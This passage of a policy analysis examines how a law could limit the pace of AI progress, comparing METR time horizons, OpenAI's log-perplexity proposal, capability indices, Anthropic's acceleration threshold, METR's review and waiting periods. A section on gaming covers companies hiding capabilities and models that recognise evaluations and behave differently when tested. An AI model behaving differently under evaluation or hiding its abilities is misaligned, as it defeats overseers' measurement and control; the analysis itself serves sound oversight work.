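If the best model today had a horizon of 16 hours, the best model a year later would have a horizon of about 58 hours (a week and a half of 40-hour weeks) at the slowest of these rates and 275 hours (nearly seven weeks) at the fastest. The rate measured from 2024 describes recent progress better if something lasting changed around then, but it relies on fewer models, so one or two unusual releases can change it a lot.

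In a law against acceleration, the baseline's start date could matter more than the permitted multiple. Suppose the limit is one and a half times the baseline rate. With the 2019 baseline, horizons could legally double no faster than every 131 days, and developers who have kept to the trend since 2024 would already be in breach. The 2024 baseline would let horizons double every 59 days, or grow about 71-fold a year.

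A law would also have to specify whether it measures growth in hours or in doublings. METR's revised time horizons are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February. That increase of 426 minutes is larger than all the progress made up to Opus 4.5, but it amounts to 1.3 doublings, compared with the 0.8 that the 89-day trend would have predicted. Doublings are the more sensible unit, because a limit on hours gained per year would eventually forbid growth even if the doubling time stayed constant.

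METR's time-horizon scale currently stops being useful at about 16 hours. Globaia, in an explainer on AI progress, puts the longest horizon at roughly 17 hours in April 2026 and notes that METR considers anything above 16 less reliable. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks around that length, and its suite has few that long. When a model completes nearly every task, the estimate depends on extrapolating a curve shaped largely by easier tasks. Better performance can then lower the estimate. If Claude Opus 4.6 had also completed all the short tasks it failed, its estimated horizon would have been about 25% shorter, because the fitted curve would have fallen more steeply and crossed 50% sooner. Longer tasks would fix the problem, but they would require paying skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one.

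Transformer also doubts that the tasks resemble real work. It argues that METR should have led with its results on tasks that better represent what software engineers do, and that those results would have attracted much less attention.

The apparent speed-up in 2024 may partly reflect the mix of tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, and one that gets each step right 97% of the time completes it 54% of the time. The same improvement raises success on single-step tasks by only two percentage points, so progress may look faster once models have mastered short tasks and are measured on longer ones. Whether this counts as a real acceleration depends on the purpose of the law, and it does if the concern is AI that can work alone for days.

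### Log-perplexity and the common limit

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published a post in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that doesn't involve tasks at all. Researchers give a pretrained model text it has never seen and check how much probability it gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. For N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N]

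where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, and so on. Perplexity itself is e raised to this number. A model that is always torn between ten equally likely tokens has a perplexity of 10, and one that predicts everything with certainty has a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0. Lower is better.

OpenAI uses a held-out sample of its internal code, which the Hindustan Times describes as a fixed snapshot. Pachocki links the following scores to abilities.

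| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model and reported ability |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 | 2.14 | An unnamed later model: groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Future models: new capabilities of an unknown kind |

Pachocki's case rests on the view that pretraining creates a model's latent abilities, often without anybody predicting them, and that later training mostly draws them out. Benchmarks become less useful over time, whereas OpenAI has tracked perplexity for years. Perplexity also works the same way no matter how much of the research AI does. He thinks the most dangerous form of automation may be AI that discovers better pretraining methods. OpenAI gave its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before one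 model suddenly began to solve them, and he thinks a similar surge of discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He doubts that research on alignment and monitoring could keep up.

He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Once developers reach the milestone, they would set the next limit and milestone.

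Pachocki doesn't name a first limit. He singles out the range from 0.68 to 0.70, but there he asks developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and how to attack their safety cases, before anyone uses one. PYMNTS points out that he doesn't give a date either. Reuters, as relayed by International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), adds that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it.

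The proposal limits the capability level, even though OpenAI presents it as groundwork for pacing. Developers could approach the first limit as fast as they liked. In the earlier inequality, the perplexity limit holds down C until the milestone shows that G has risen. How much this would slow developers depends entirely on how hard the milestone is to reach, which the proposal does not yet specify.

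Many of the replies welcomed the disclosure more than the limit. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who calls perplexity a natural thing to track and limit in many possible pacing regimes. One of her colleagues, writing in a personal capacity, isn't sure it is exactly the right measure but prefers it to computing power alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing more efficiently. Mowshowitz wants every company to publish its scores. He says they needn't be comparable between companies at first, because comparing successive models from one company is already informative. Anthropic hadn't published any scores. He thinks securities law may be the reason, as the company had just gone public and was in a quiet period until December 14.

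### How well would log-perplexity work?

Two companies can't directly compare their models' scores, because their tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, may split the same text differently. Suppose one model's tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and another's splits it into 200. If both models have a total error of 200 on the file, the first has a log-perplexity of 0.8 and the second has one of 1.0. This difference comes entirely from the tokenizers, yet it is two and a half times the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

 

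OpenAI's own graph may have this problem. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that it doesn't correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer produces fewer, longer tokens, each is harder to predict, and the uncorrected graph would understate progress at that point.

Dividing the total error by the file's length in bytes solves this problem, because that length doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Both models in the example then score 0.29 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, expects that companies may have to report this figure instead. He also published the first direct comparison. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's dataset and reported 0.819, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison works because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer and has access to the dataset, which Suleyman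 acknowledges is a special case.

Evaluators using bits per byte would still have to choose a text. A model that has seen more code during training predicts code better, without necessarily being more capable at anything else. Pachocki concedes this when he explains that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. To compare rival companies' models on the same test, someone has to assemble a varied collection of text that none of the companies has trained on and keep it secret from all of them. OpenAI's codebase can't be used for this because OpenAI knows it well and Anthropic has never seen it.

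The bigger weakness is that log-perplexity misses most of what developers gain after pretraining. Pachocki says that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, drastically increases capabilities without lowering perplexity. Mowshowitz sees little difference on the graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, but their ECI scores differ by 27 points. He adds that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar log-perplexity scores; their ECI scores differ by 21 points. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

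Equal improvements on this scale also don't have equal value. Some of the next tokens in any text are unpredictable, so even a perfect model's log-perplexity would be above zero, and nobody knows where this floor is. If the floor is 0.3, an improvement from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 13% of the remaining error. If it is 0.6, the same improvement removes 38%. Pachocki expects small improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. If he is right, a fixed cap on the yearly fall in log-perplexity would become looser in practice each year.

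Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI admits it held out only a small amount of data.

Finally, a score can't be used to predict what a model will be able to do. Pachocki says it wasn't at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which perplexity, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, replied that no one on Earth had predicted it. Mowshowitz questions whether lower perplexity caused the leap in mathematics at all, because so much else improved at the same time. This is a serious problem for a limit on the level of capability, because a regulator could enforce a limit of 0.70 but would have trouble explaining why 0.72 is safe.

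### When the measures disagree

A single period can look like an acceleration on one measure and like a standstill on another.

| Period | ECI | METR time horizon | OpenAI's log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to December 2025 | 90% faster from April 2024 | 40% faster from October 2024 | Little change overall |
| 2026 | Steady at about 14 points a year | Soon too long to measure reliably | Steep improvement |

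The disagreement in the first period arose mainly because OpenAI's gains came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. In 2026 its pretraining began to improve again, starting with GPT-5.3 according to Mowshowitz, but the ECI shows no matching change. At the end of August, Claude Fable 5 still had the best score in Epoch AI's data, about two and a half points below the trend line.

Part of the difference in 2026 comes from which models are included. Epoch AI scores publicly available models, whereas OpenAI's graph includes one that it hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi finds the same pattern at Anthropic. One can argue from the public models alone that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate hasn't otherwise changed. That argument fails when the internal models are included, and METR estimates that progress there has become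 about 1.9 times as fast.

Even two versions of the same index can disagree, as Epoch AI's and Anthropic's did about Claude Mythos. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version, which uses the company's own set of benchmarks. His best guess is that Anthropic includes more coding and more tasks that require a model to act on its own, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch AI's index. He would give more weight to Anthropic's version because he thinks coding and acting independently matter more for starting a feedback loop in AI research. That is reasonable for a law about recursive self-improvement, but regulators would have to rely on a company's private tests to regulate that company.

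### How companies could game the measures

Companies currently want their models to look good, and the familiar way to cheat on a benchmark is to train on its questions. Under a speed limit, a company close to the limit would instead want its newest model to look weaker than it is. If the law measured acceleration, the company would also want its earlier progress to look as fast as possible, so that its recent progress would look like less of a speedup.

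Companies could lower an ECI score by choosing which version of a model to submit. GPT-5.5 scores 158.7, but GPT-5.5 Instant, which came out less than two weeks later, scores 143.6. The difference is more than a year of progress at the current rate. A company could also give the model less time to reason or withhold its tools. Or it could concentrate on abilities that no benchmark in the index covers, and comply with the law while developing a more dangerous model.

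Time horizons can be manipulated in similar ways. The suite has so few long tasks that failing a handful of them would noticeably shorten a model's measured horizon. A company could also shorten it by choosing whose times are used as the human baseline. On tasks drawn from METR's own code, METR's engineers were roughly ten times as fast as the outside contractors it timed. If a company could hire experts who were ten times as fast on every task, the model's horizon would shrink by the same factor, which would hide almost ten months of growth at the 89-day doubling time.

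The simplest way to game log-perplexity is to move computing power from pretraining to later training, where progress doesn't affect the score. A company could also leave out code during pretraining and add it afterwards, or submit a copy of the model saved before pretraining finished. Regulators would struggle to prove this was cheating. Pachocki says new methods can blur the line between the phases of training, so a legal definition of the "base model" might soon become outdated.

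Models might also distort the results without anyone at the company intending it. Pachocki expects them to become better at recognizing when they are being evaluated, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it. Log-perplexity is probably less vulnerable to this than the other measures, because researchers can calculate it before a model has learned to carry out tasks.

Regulators could make all of this harder by running the tests themselves, on secret material, with access to every version of a model and the settings at which it performs best. They could also use several measures at once, so that a company would have to manipulate all of them. But they would then have to decide what to do when the measures give different results. If any one measure could trigger the limit, the limit would probably have applied in both 2024 and 2026. If all three were needed to trigger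 it, it would have applied in neither year, and a company could keep it from ever applying by manipulating whichever measure was easiest.

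## Thresholds that define a dangerous speed-up, and how one was judged in 2026

Three leading AI companies already have a speed threshold in their safety policies. Under these policies, a company promises extra precautions once its models, or its research as a whole, reach a stated point. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had reached its speed threshold, about three months after reporting that it had not. The events of those months provide the best record so far of how people judge an acceleration in practice.

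### What the policies count as dangerous

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold that can be met in two ways, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that the company gets as far in one year as it would have in two at its baseline rate. Anthropic has to "observe or expect" this doubling, and the policy adds some conditions.

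- Anthropic compares its pace with what it would expect if AI contributed little to the research, and also with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- It must seem likely that the trend, if it continued, would lead to an even greater acceleration.

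The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contain rough equivalents.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up | 2 times | 5 times | "Substantially" faster |
| Baseline | Progress without significant help from AI | Progress in 2024 | Historical rates |
| Duration | Stated as progress over one year | Several months | Not stated |
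| Consequence | More monitoring, security and alignment work | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Tighter security, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |

On the invented index, with a baseline of 15 points a year, Anthropic would reach its threshold at 30 points a year and OpenAI at 75. A company moving at 60 points a year would be dangerously fast by Anthropic's standard but not by OpenAI's. OpenAI promises the stricter response, which is to stop, but only at a speed far above Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI would also reach its threshold by building an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. Google DeepMind doesn't give a number, which leaves the decision almost entirely to its own judgment.

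OpenAI's baseline is the easiest to apply, because 2024 is over and its measured rate of progress won't change much. Anthropic's is partly hypothetical, since nobody can observe how fast the company would have moved in 2026 without AI. Using the company's fastest earlier progress as the baseline, rather than its average, can also make a large difference. Suppose a company averaged 15 points a year before AI began to help, but gained 18 points a year during its best long stretch. Double the average is 30 points a year, while double the best stretch is 36, or 2.4 times the average. If the company sped up to 2.2 times its average rate, it would exceed the first threshold but not the second.

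### From the February report to the prospectus

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It based this partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR reviewed this part of the report in May and thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, although METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no such problem in how the company presented its evidence.

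METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests. Its most important criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before AI could do all of the research itself.

Anthropic addressed partial automation in April, in the system card (the technical report released with a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, quotes the company's judgment that it was "well short of" a sustained doubling attributable to AI. Anthropic added that the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgment.

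Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated its threshold for automated research. By then AI had made the company's research significantly faster, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), but Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, though it believed AI had been a key factor in keeping progress fast since then.

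METR later reviewed this report too, with access to the unredacted version. By its calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. That is below 2, so the public statement was literally correct, but readers could not tell whether the company was far below its threshold or 1.5% short of it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that it had not.

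Anthropic published two more estimates that autumn. Zvi reports that it put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and at about 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Both are lower than the figure METR derived from the private August report, which suggests that the estimates depended a good deal on the method and the models included.

Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public and had to warn investors of business risks in its prospectus. In the first version, filed on October 26, the company cautioned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. In the November 2 version, it admitted that this had happened before and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

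### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On November 5, METR published its review of the August report together with a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff had worked on the study from August 12 to October 29 to find out whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration AI had caused, and whether anything was likely to hold it back soon.

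Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for its unreleased models, the amounts of computing it had used for training, and data on how much more efficient its methods had become. It also shared headcounts, internal surveys, code output by team, and its spending on AI agents. METR conducted about 15 interviews with key staff on topics the two sides had agreed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers who specialize in measuring this acceleration helped throughout. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share even with METR.

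The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is appropriately wider than the confidence interval, which can't account for every doubt about whether the index measures the right thing.

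One such doubt is that progress on "messy" tasks may not have sped up as much as progress on the work in the index, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report this caution from METR in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. The baseline may also be too low. If Anthropic improved unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration.

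*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of Claude Mythos Preview by Forecasting AI Futures, raises a third possibility. Anthropic may optimize its models more for its internal benchmarks than for other people's, which would inflate its scores. This would produce a false acceleration only if Anthropic were optimizing for these benchmarks more than it used to, because a constant bias would raise the old scores as well as the new ones.

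METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card mainly because of the unreleased models. Anthropic had three, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October.

A simplified example shows how much a few recent models can matter. Suppose a company's baseline is 15 points a year, and its released models gain 17 points in the first eight months after October 2025. That is a rate of 25.5 points a year, or 1.7 times the baseline. Four months later, the company has an unreleased model that is another 11.5 points better. It has now gained 28.5 points in a year, or 1.9 times the baseline. But the last four months alone were at a rate of 34.5 points a year, or 2.3 times the baseline. The average rises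 only slightly even though the company is already moving faster than twice its old speed. (METR fitted trend lines, which average in a similar way, and did not report a separate figure for the last few months.)

METR's result surprised people who had followed the question closely. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that METR found a doubling because it was looking for one. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

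Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check most of this. METR's full report is about 100 pages long, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published version. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on that material, and some of them did. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgment more than would be ideal.

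Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument against telling the public, but it doesn't apply to a government agency that can keep secrets. Zvi wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

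### How much of the speed-up did AI cause?

METR's best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) stresses how uncertain METR considers the number. The share matters because of how companies word their thresholds. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 times the old rate, and AI's 80% share of that increase is 0.72 times the old rate. On this simple accounting, AI alone would have made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast.

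In April, Anthropic asked whether AI had caused a doubling of the rate of progress. If AI were responsible for 80% of the extra progress, the total rate would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate to meet that test. Under the current policy, 2 times the old rate is enough as long as AI plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling. With the same 80% share, a total of 2.1 times the old rate would therefore pass the current threshold but not April's.

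METR reached its guess partly by ruling out other explanations. The computing power Anthropic used for training grew every year, but METR is confident that this growth had not sped up. Growth at the old rate is already part of the baseline, so it can't explain a rise above it. This counts against the suggestion in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* that Mythos Preview's jump might have come from its being a larger kind of model, and that progress would slow again once computing power returned to its trend.

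Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted so long. METR agrees that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. However, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, so outsiders can't judge whether 60% or 90% would have fit the evidence just as well.

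In a note from July 2026, Kwa tried to estimate AI's contribution from a public number, the eightfold rise in code merged per person at Anthropic. Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, because researchers also think, read, plan experiments and talk to each other. Kwa starts with a standard formula from economics,

U = M^β

where M is the increase in code output, β is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and U is the resulting increase in what each researcher gets done (the researcher uplift). If they spent half of their time coding, U = 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The formula assumes that AI doesn't help with anything except code, which makes the estimate cautious.

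Amdahl's law suggests the objection that faster coding achieves little while the rest of the work stays slow. Kwa replies that if this were strictly true, researchers wouldn't produce eight times as much code. If every unit of code needed a fixed amount of other work to be useful, people who had spent half their time coding could at most double their output, even if coding took no time, so they would have no use for more than twice as much code. The eightfold rise therefore rules out the extreme form of the objection, provided that researchers spend their time sensibly. Under a range of more moderate assumptions, Kwa still gets an uplift between about 2.75 and 2.9.

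Research also needs computing power for experiments, and AI assistance doesn't supply any. Kwa borrows a rough formula from Greenblatt, in which

research speed-up = U^0.55 × K^0.45

and K is the increase in computing power. If K stays at 1, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of about 3.5. This explains how Anthropic could say that it was well short of a doubling while its researchers were getting more than twice as much done.

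The results depend on numbers that nobody outside the company knows. In a METR trial, open-source developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't, although the comparison covers only ten developers and older models. Researchers also have AI write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page showing how a project's parts depend on each other. If half of the new code is padding of either kind, useful output rose fourfold. Kwa's two formulas then give the following research speed-ups.

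| Share of time spent coding before AI | Useful code up 8 times | Useful code up 4 times |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 2.2 | 1.7 |

Code counts are therefore good evidence that AI is speeding up research, but they don't reliably show whether the speed-up is above or below 2. Kwa's central estimate for the uplift from coding agents is about 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

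His note also shows a gap in any threshold that counts only AI's contribution. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift climbed to 3.5, the first change would make research 2.5 times as fast and the second would double its speed, for a total of about 5 times. Anthropic would only just be reaching its threshold, because growth in computing doesn't count towards it. People who fear AI that improves itself may accept this, but those who fear that society can't keep up have no reason to ignore the speed-up from computing.

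Researchers' own estimates of how much faster AI makes them are unreliable. In METR's trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Their inexperience with the tools partly explains this, and Anthropic's staff don't have that problem. In informal polls on the company's internal chat, staff with access to its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

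Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines a smaller claim, a fourfold gain. Taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers this very unlikely, and the same test makes a twelvefold gain hard to believe. If researcher uplift really were twelvefold, Greenblatt's formula would put research at nearly four times its old speed, well above METR's interval.

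The polls may still be informative, because staff were describing the newest model, and the research it helped with in October could not yet have affected many benchmark scores. A doubling in reported gains within a few months might mean that the measured acceleration is about to grow, or equally that staff enjoyed the new model.

Another randomized trial would be the best way to settle how much AI contributes. According to Kwa, METR found that it could no longer run one because developers were too reluctant to work without AI. Regulators may therefore be unable to use the most reliable method now that they have begun to need the answer.

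### Applying a limit of exactly 2

Suppose a law had forbidden any company to improve its models more than twice as fast as its baseline, and a court had to apply it using METR's main result. The estimate of 1.9 is below the limit, but the interval runs from 1.5, which would be comfortably legal, to 2.8, which would be a serious breach. The true figure is almost as likely to be above 2 as below it. Whichever side had the burden of proof would lose, because the government couldn't rule out 1.5 and the company couldn't rule out 2.8.

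A slightly higher or lower estimate would still have been inconclusive. METR's interval runs from 79% to 147% of its estimate. If those proportions stay the same, the whole interval lies above 2 only when the estimate is above about 2.5, and below 2 only when the estimate is below about 1.4. If the estimate falls between those values, whoever has the burden of proof loses. METR had eleven weeks, unusually good access, and a year of data since the apparent change in trend, so a regulator shouldn't expect to do much better.

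Lawmakers could judge compliance by the estimate and ignore the interval. Anthropic, at 1.9, would then have been within the limit, but one strong new model might have put it over without any change in how the company worked. The choice of baseline would have mattered just as much. Against a baseline rate 10% lower, the same recent progress would have been 2.1 times as fast.

### The threshold declared met

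Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, is dated November 9, four days after METR's report. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also thought the model was not close to replacing its research staff. The next day, Anthropic filed another version of its prospectus and declared in it that the threshold had been met. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

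The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model, the other concerns where the research is heading, and the policy explicitly allows Anthropic to act on expectations. Acting on expectations makes sense because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them. A company that waits for the scores to prove a doubling may by then have been working at the doubled rate for months. In the filing, Anthropic described much of its evidence as "derived from lagging indicators".

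But an expectation is much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic didn't tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for a future model, and Anthropic redacted them. Anthropic expected enough acceleration to declare the threshold met. Another company with the same evidence could expect a little less and decide the threshold had not been met, and an outsider would have trouble showing that it was wrong.

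The declaration may be less contrary to Anthropic's interests than it seems, which weakens one reason to trust it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, interprets the prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Investors who accept that plan would regard a doubling as good news. The company also had a legal reason to disclose, since leaving a known risk out of a prospectus can be costly. Neither point suggests that the declaration was false, but a company with no share sale planned might have said less.

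Anthropic's policy calls for several precautions when the threshold is met. The company plans to record all critical activity in AI development and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' alignment. Another goal was to outperform all the outside hackers it rewards for finding ways around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company had already met this goal on October 6, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' attacks on its safeguards against biological weapons.

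Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes further changes that Amodei announced in November. Anthropic had moved dozens of people from model development to security, alignment and monitoring, and was raising the number to well over 100. It had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing environments to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. It was holding back the general release of some models until it could better detect misuse, and was trying out a 14-day wait before new models could help improve later ones. It might lengthen the six-week delay of its next training run if it was dissatisfied with its progress by January.

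These steps are substantial, but they cannot all be credited to the threshold. In February, Anthropic had set itself the goal of testing its safeguards better, and it reached that goal a month before declaring that the threshold had been met. Amodei called the training delay a proactive decision.

The declaration did not oblige Anthropic to slow down. The company had dropped its pledge to pause from the policy in February. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the November 10 filing, it said only that it was still evaluating the implications of having met the threshold and would publish further reports.

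## Waiting periods before a new model may help build the next

In its simplest form, a waiting period bars a company from using each new model in AI research for a fixed number of days after training ends. To enforce it, a regulator needs only the date training ended and a record of what the company then did with the model. The regulator does not have to settle whether progress has become 1.5 or 2.8 times as fast, a question that METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic left open.

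### Three lengths of wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for a federal law, one of which is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The key passages, which Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, describe recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models to make calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code that filters training data. At the other end is full recursive self-improvement, which Amodei thinks would be dangerous for any company to reach. He wants a principled way to draw a line somewhere before it.

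Amodei proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which no company could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A "qualified agency" could lengthen the wait substantially. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei suggested letting the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause is warranted, so it may be the agency he has in mind. Tech Trenches reports that the law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, and that the essay gives no bill text or sponsor for the speed limit.

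Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait, which Amodei calls an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research to make future models more capable. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that security, alignment and safety work is exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use, and that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

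In the summer, AI Futures Project had already proposed a longer wait. Its best guess is that companies should do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

| | Anthropic's hold | Amodei's proposed law | AI Futures Project's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first | Perhaps nine months |
| Models covered | Those that advance the frontier | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities | All |
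| Safety work | Exempt after clearance for internal use | Outside the ban, which concerns capabilities | Exempt if this doesn't make the rule too complex or easy to game |

The wait keeps the models that do research behind the best ones. If the best ECI score rises by 14 points a year, the gap is about half a point for a 14-day wait, 3.5 points for 90 days and 10.5 points for nine months. If progress becomes twice as fast, each gap doubles without anyone having to detect the acceleration.

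AI Futures Project also considers setting the distance directly, by barring any model above a certain ECI score from use in AI research. It thinks a cap that never rose would be feasible within a single country only if it was fairly high. A clear advantage of a cap over a wait is that a dangerously capable model doesn't become available for research just because 90 days have passed. But a cap brings back the problems of measurement. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's ECI score is 6.5 points wide, almost twice the distance that a 90-day wait creates. Companies would also want their models to score low. To counter this, AI Futures Project proposes training a model further on research tasks, which should reveal hidden abilities, and having AI auditors check whether the company trained it to hide them.

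### When a wait slows development

Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days and immediately uses each one to help build the next. If nobody could do anything useful without the newest model, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 210 days, and the company would finish fewer than two models a year instead of three.

In practice, the company still has the previous model. If research goes s times as fast with the newest model as with its predecessor, then 90 days of work with the predecessor achieve as much as 90/s days with the newest. The wait therefore lengthens the cycle by

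added days = 90 × (1 − 1/s)

The wait adds 45 days if the newest model makes research twice as fast, and nothing if it makes no difference. The following table assumes that each model improves on the last by the same factor, and that building the next one would always take 120 days with the newest model's help.

| Speed of research with the newest model, compared with its predecessor | Cycle with a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait | With a nine-month wait |
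|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 120 days | 120 days | 120 days |
| 1.2 times | 122 days | 135 days | 162 days |
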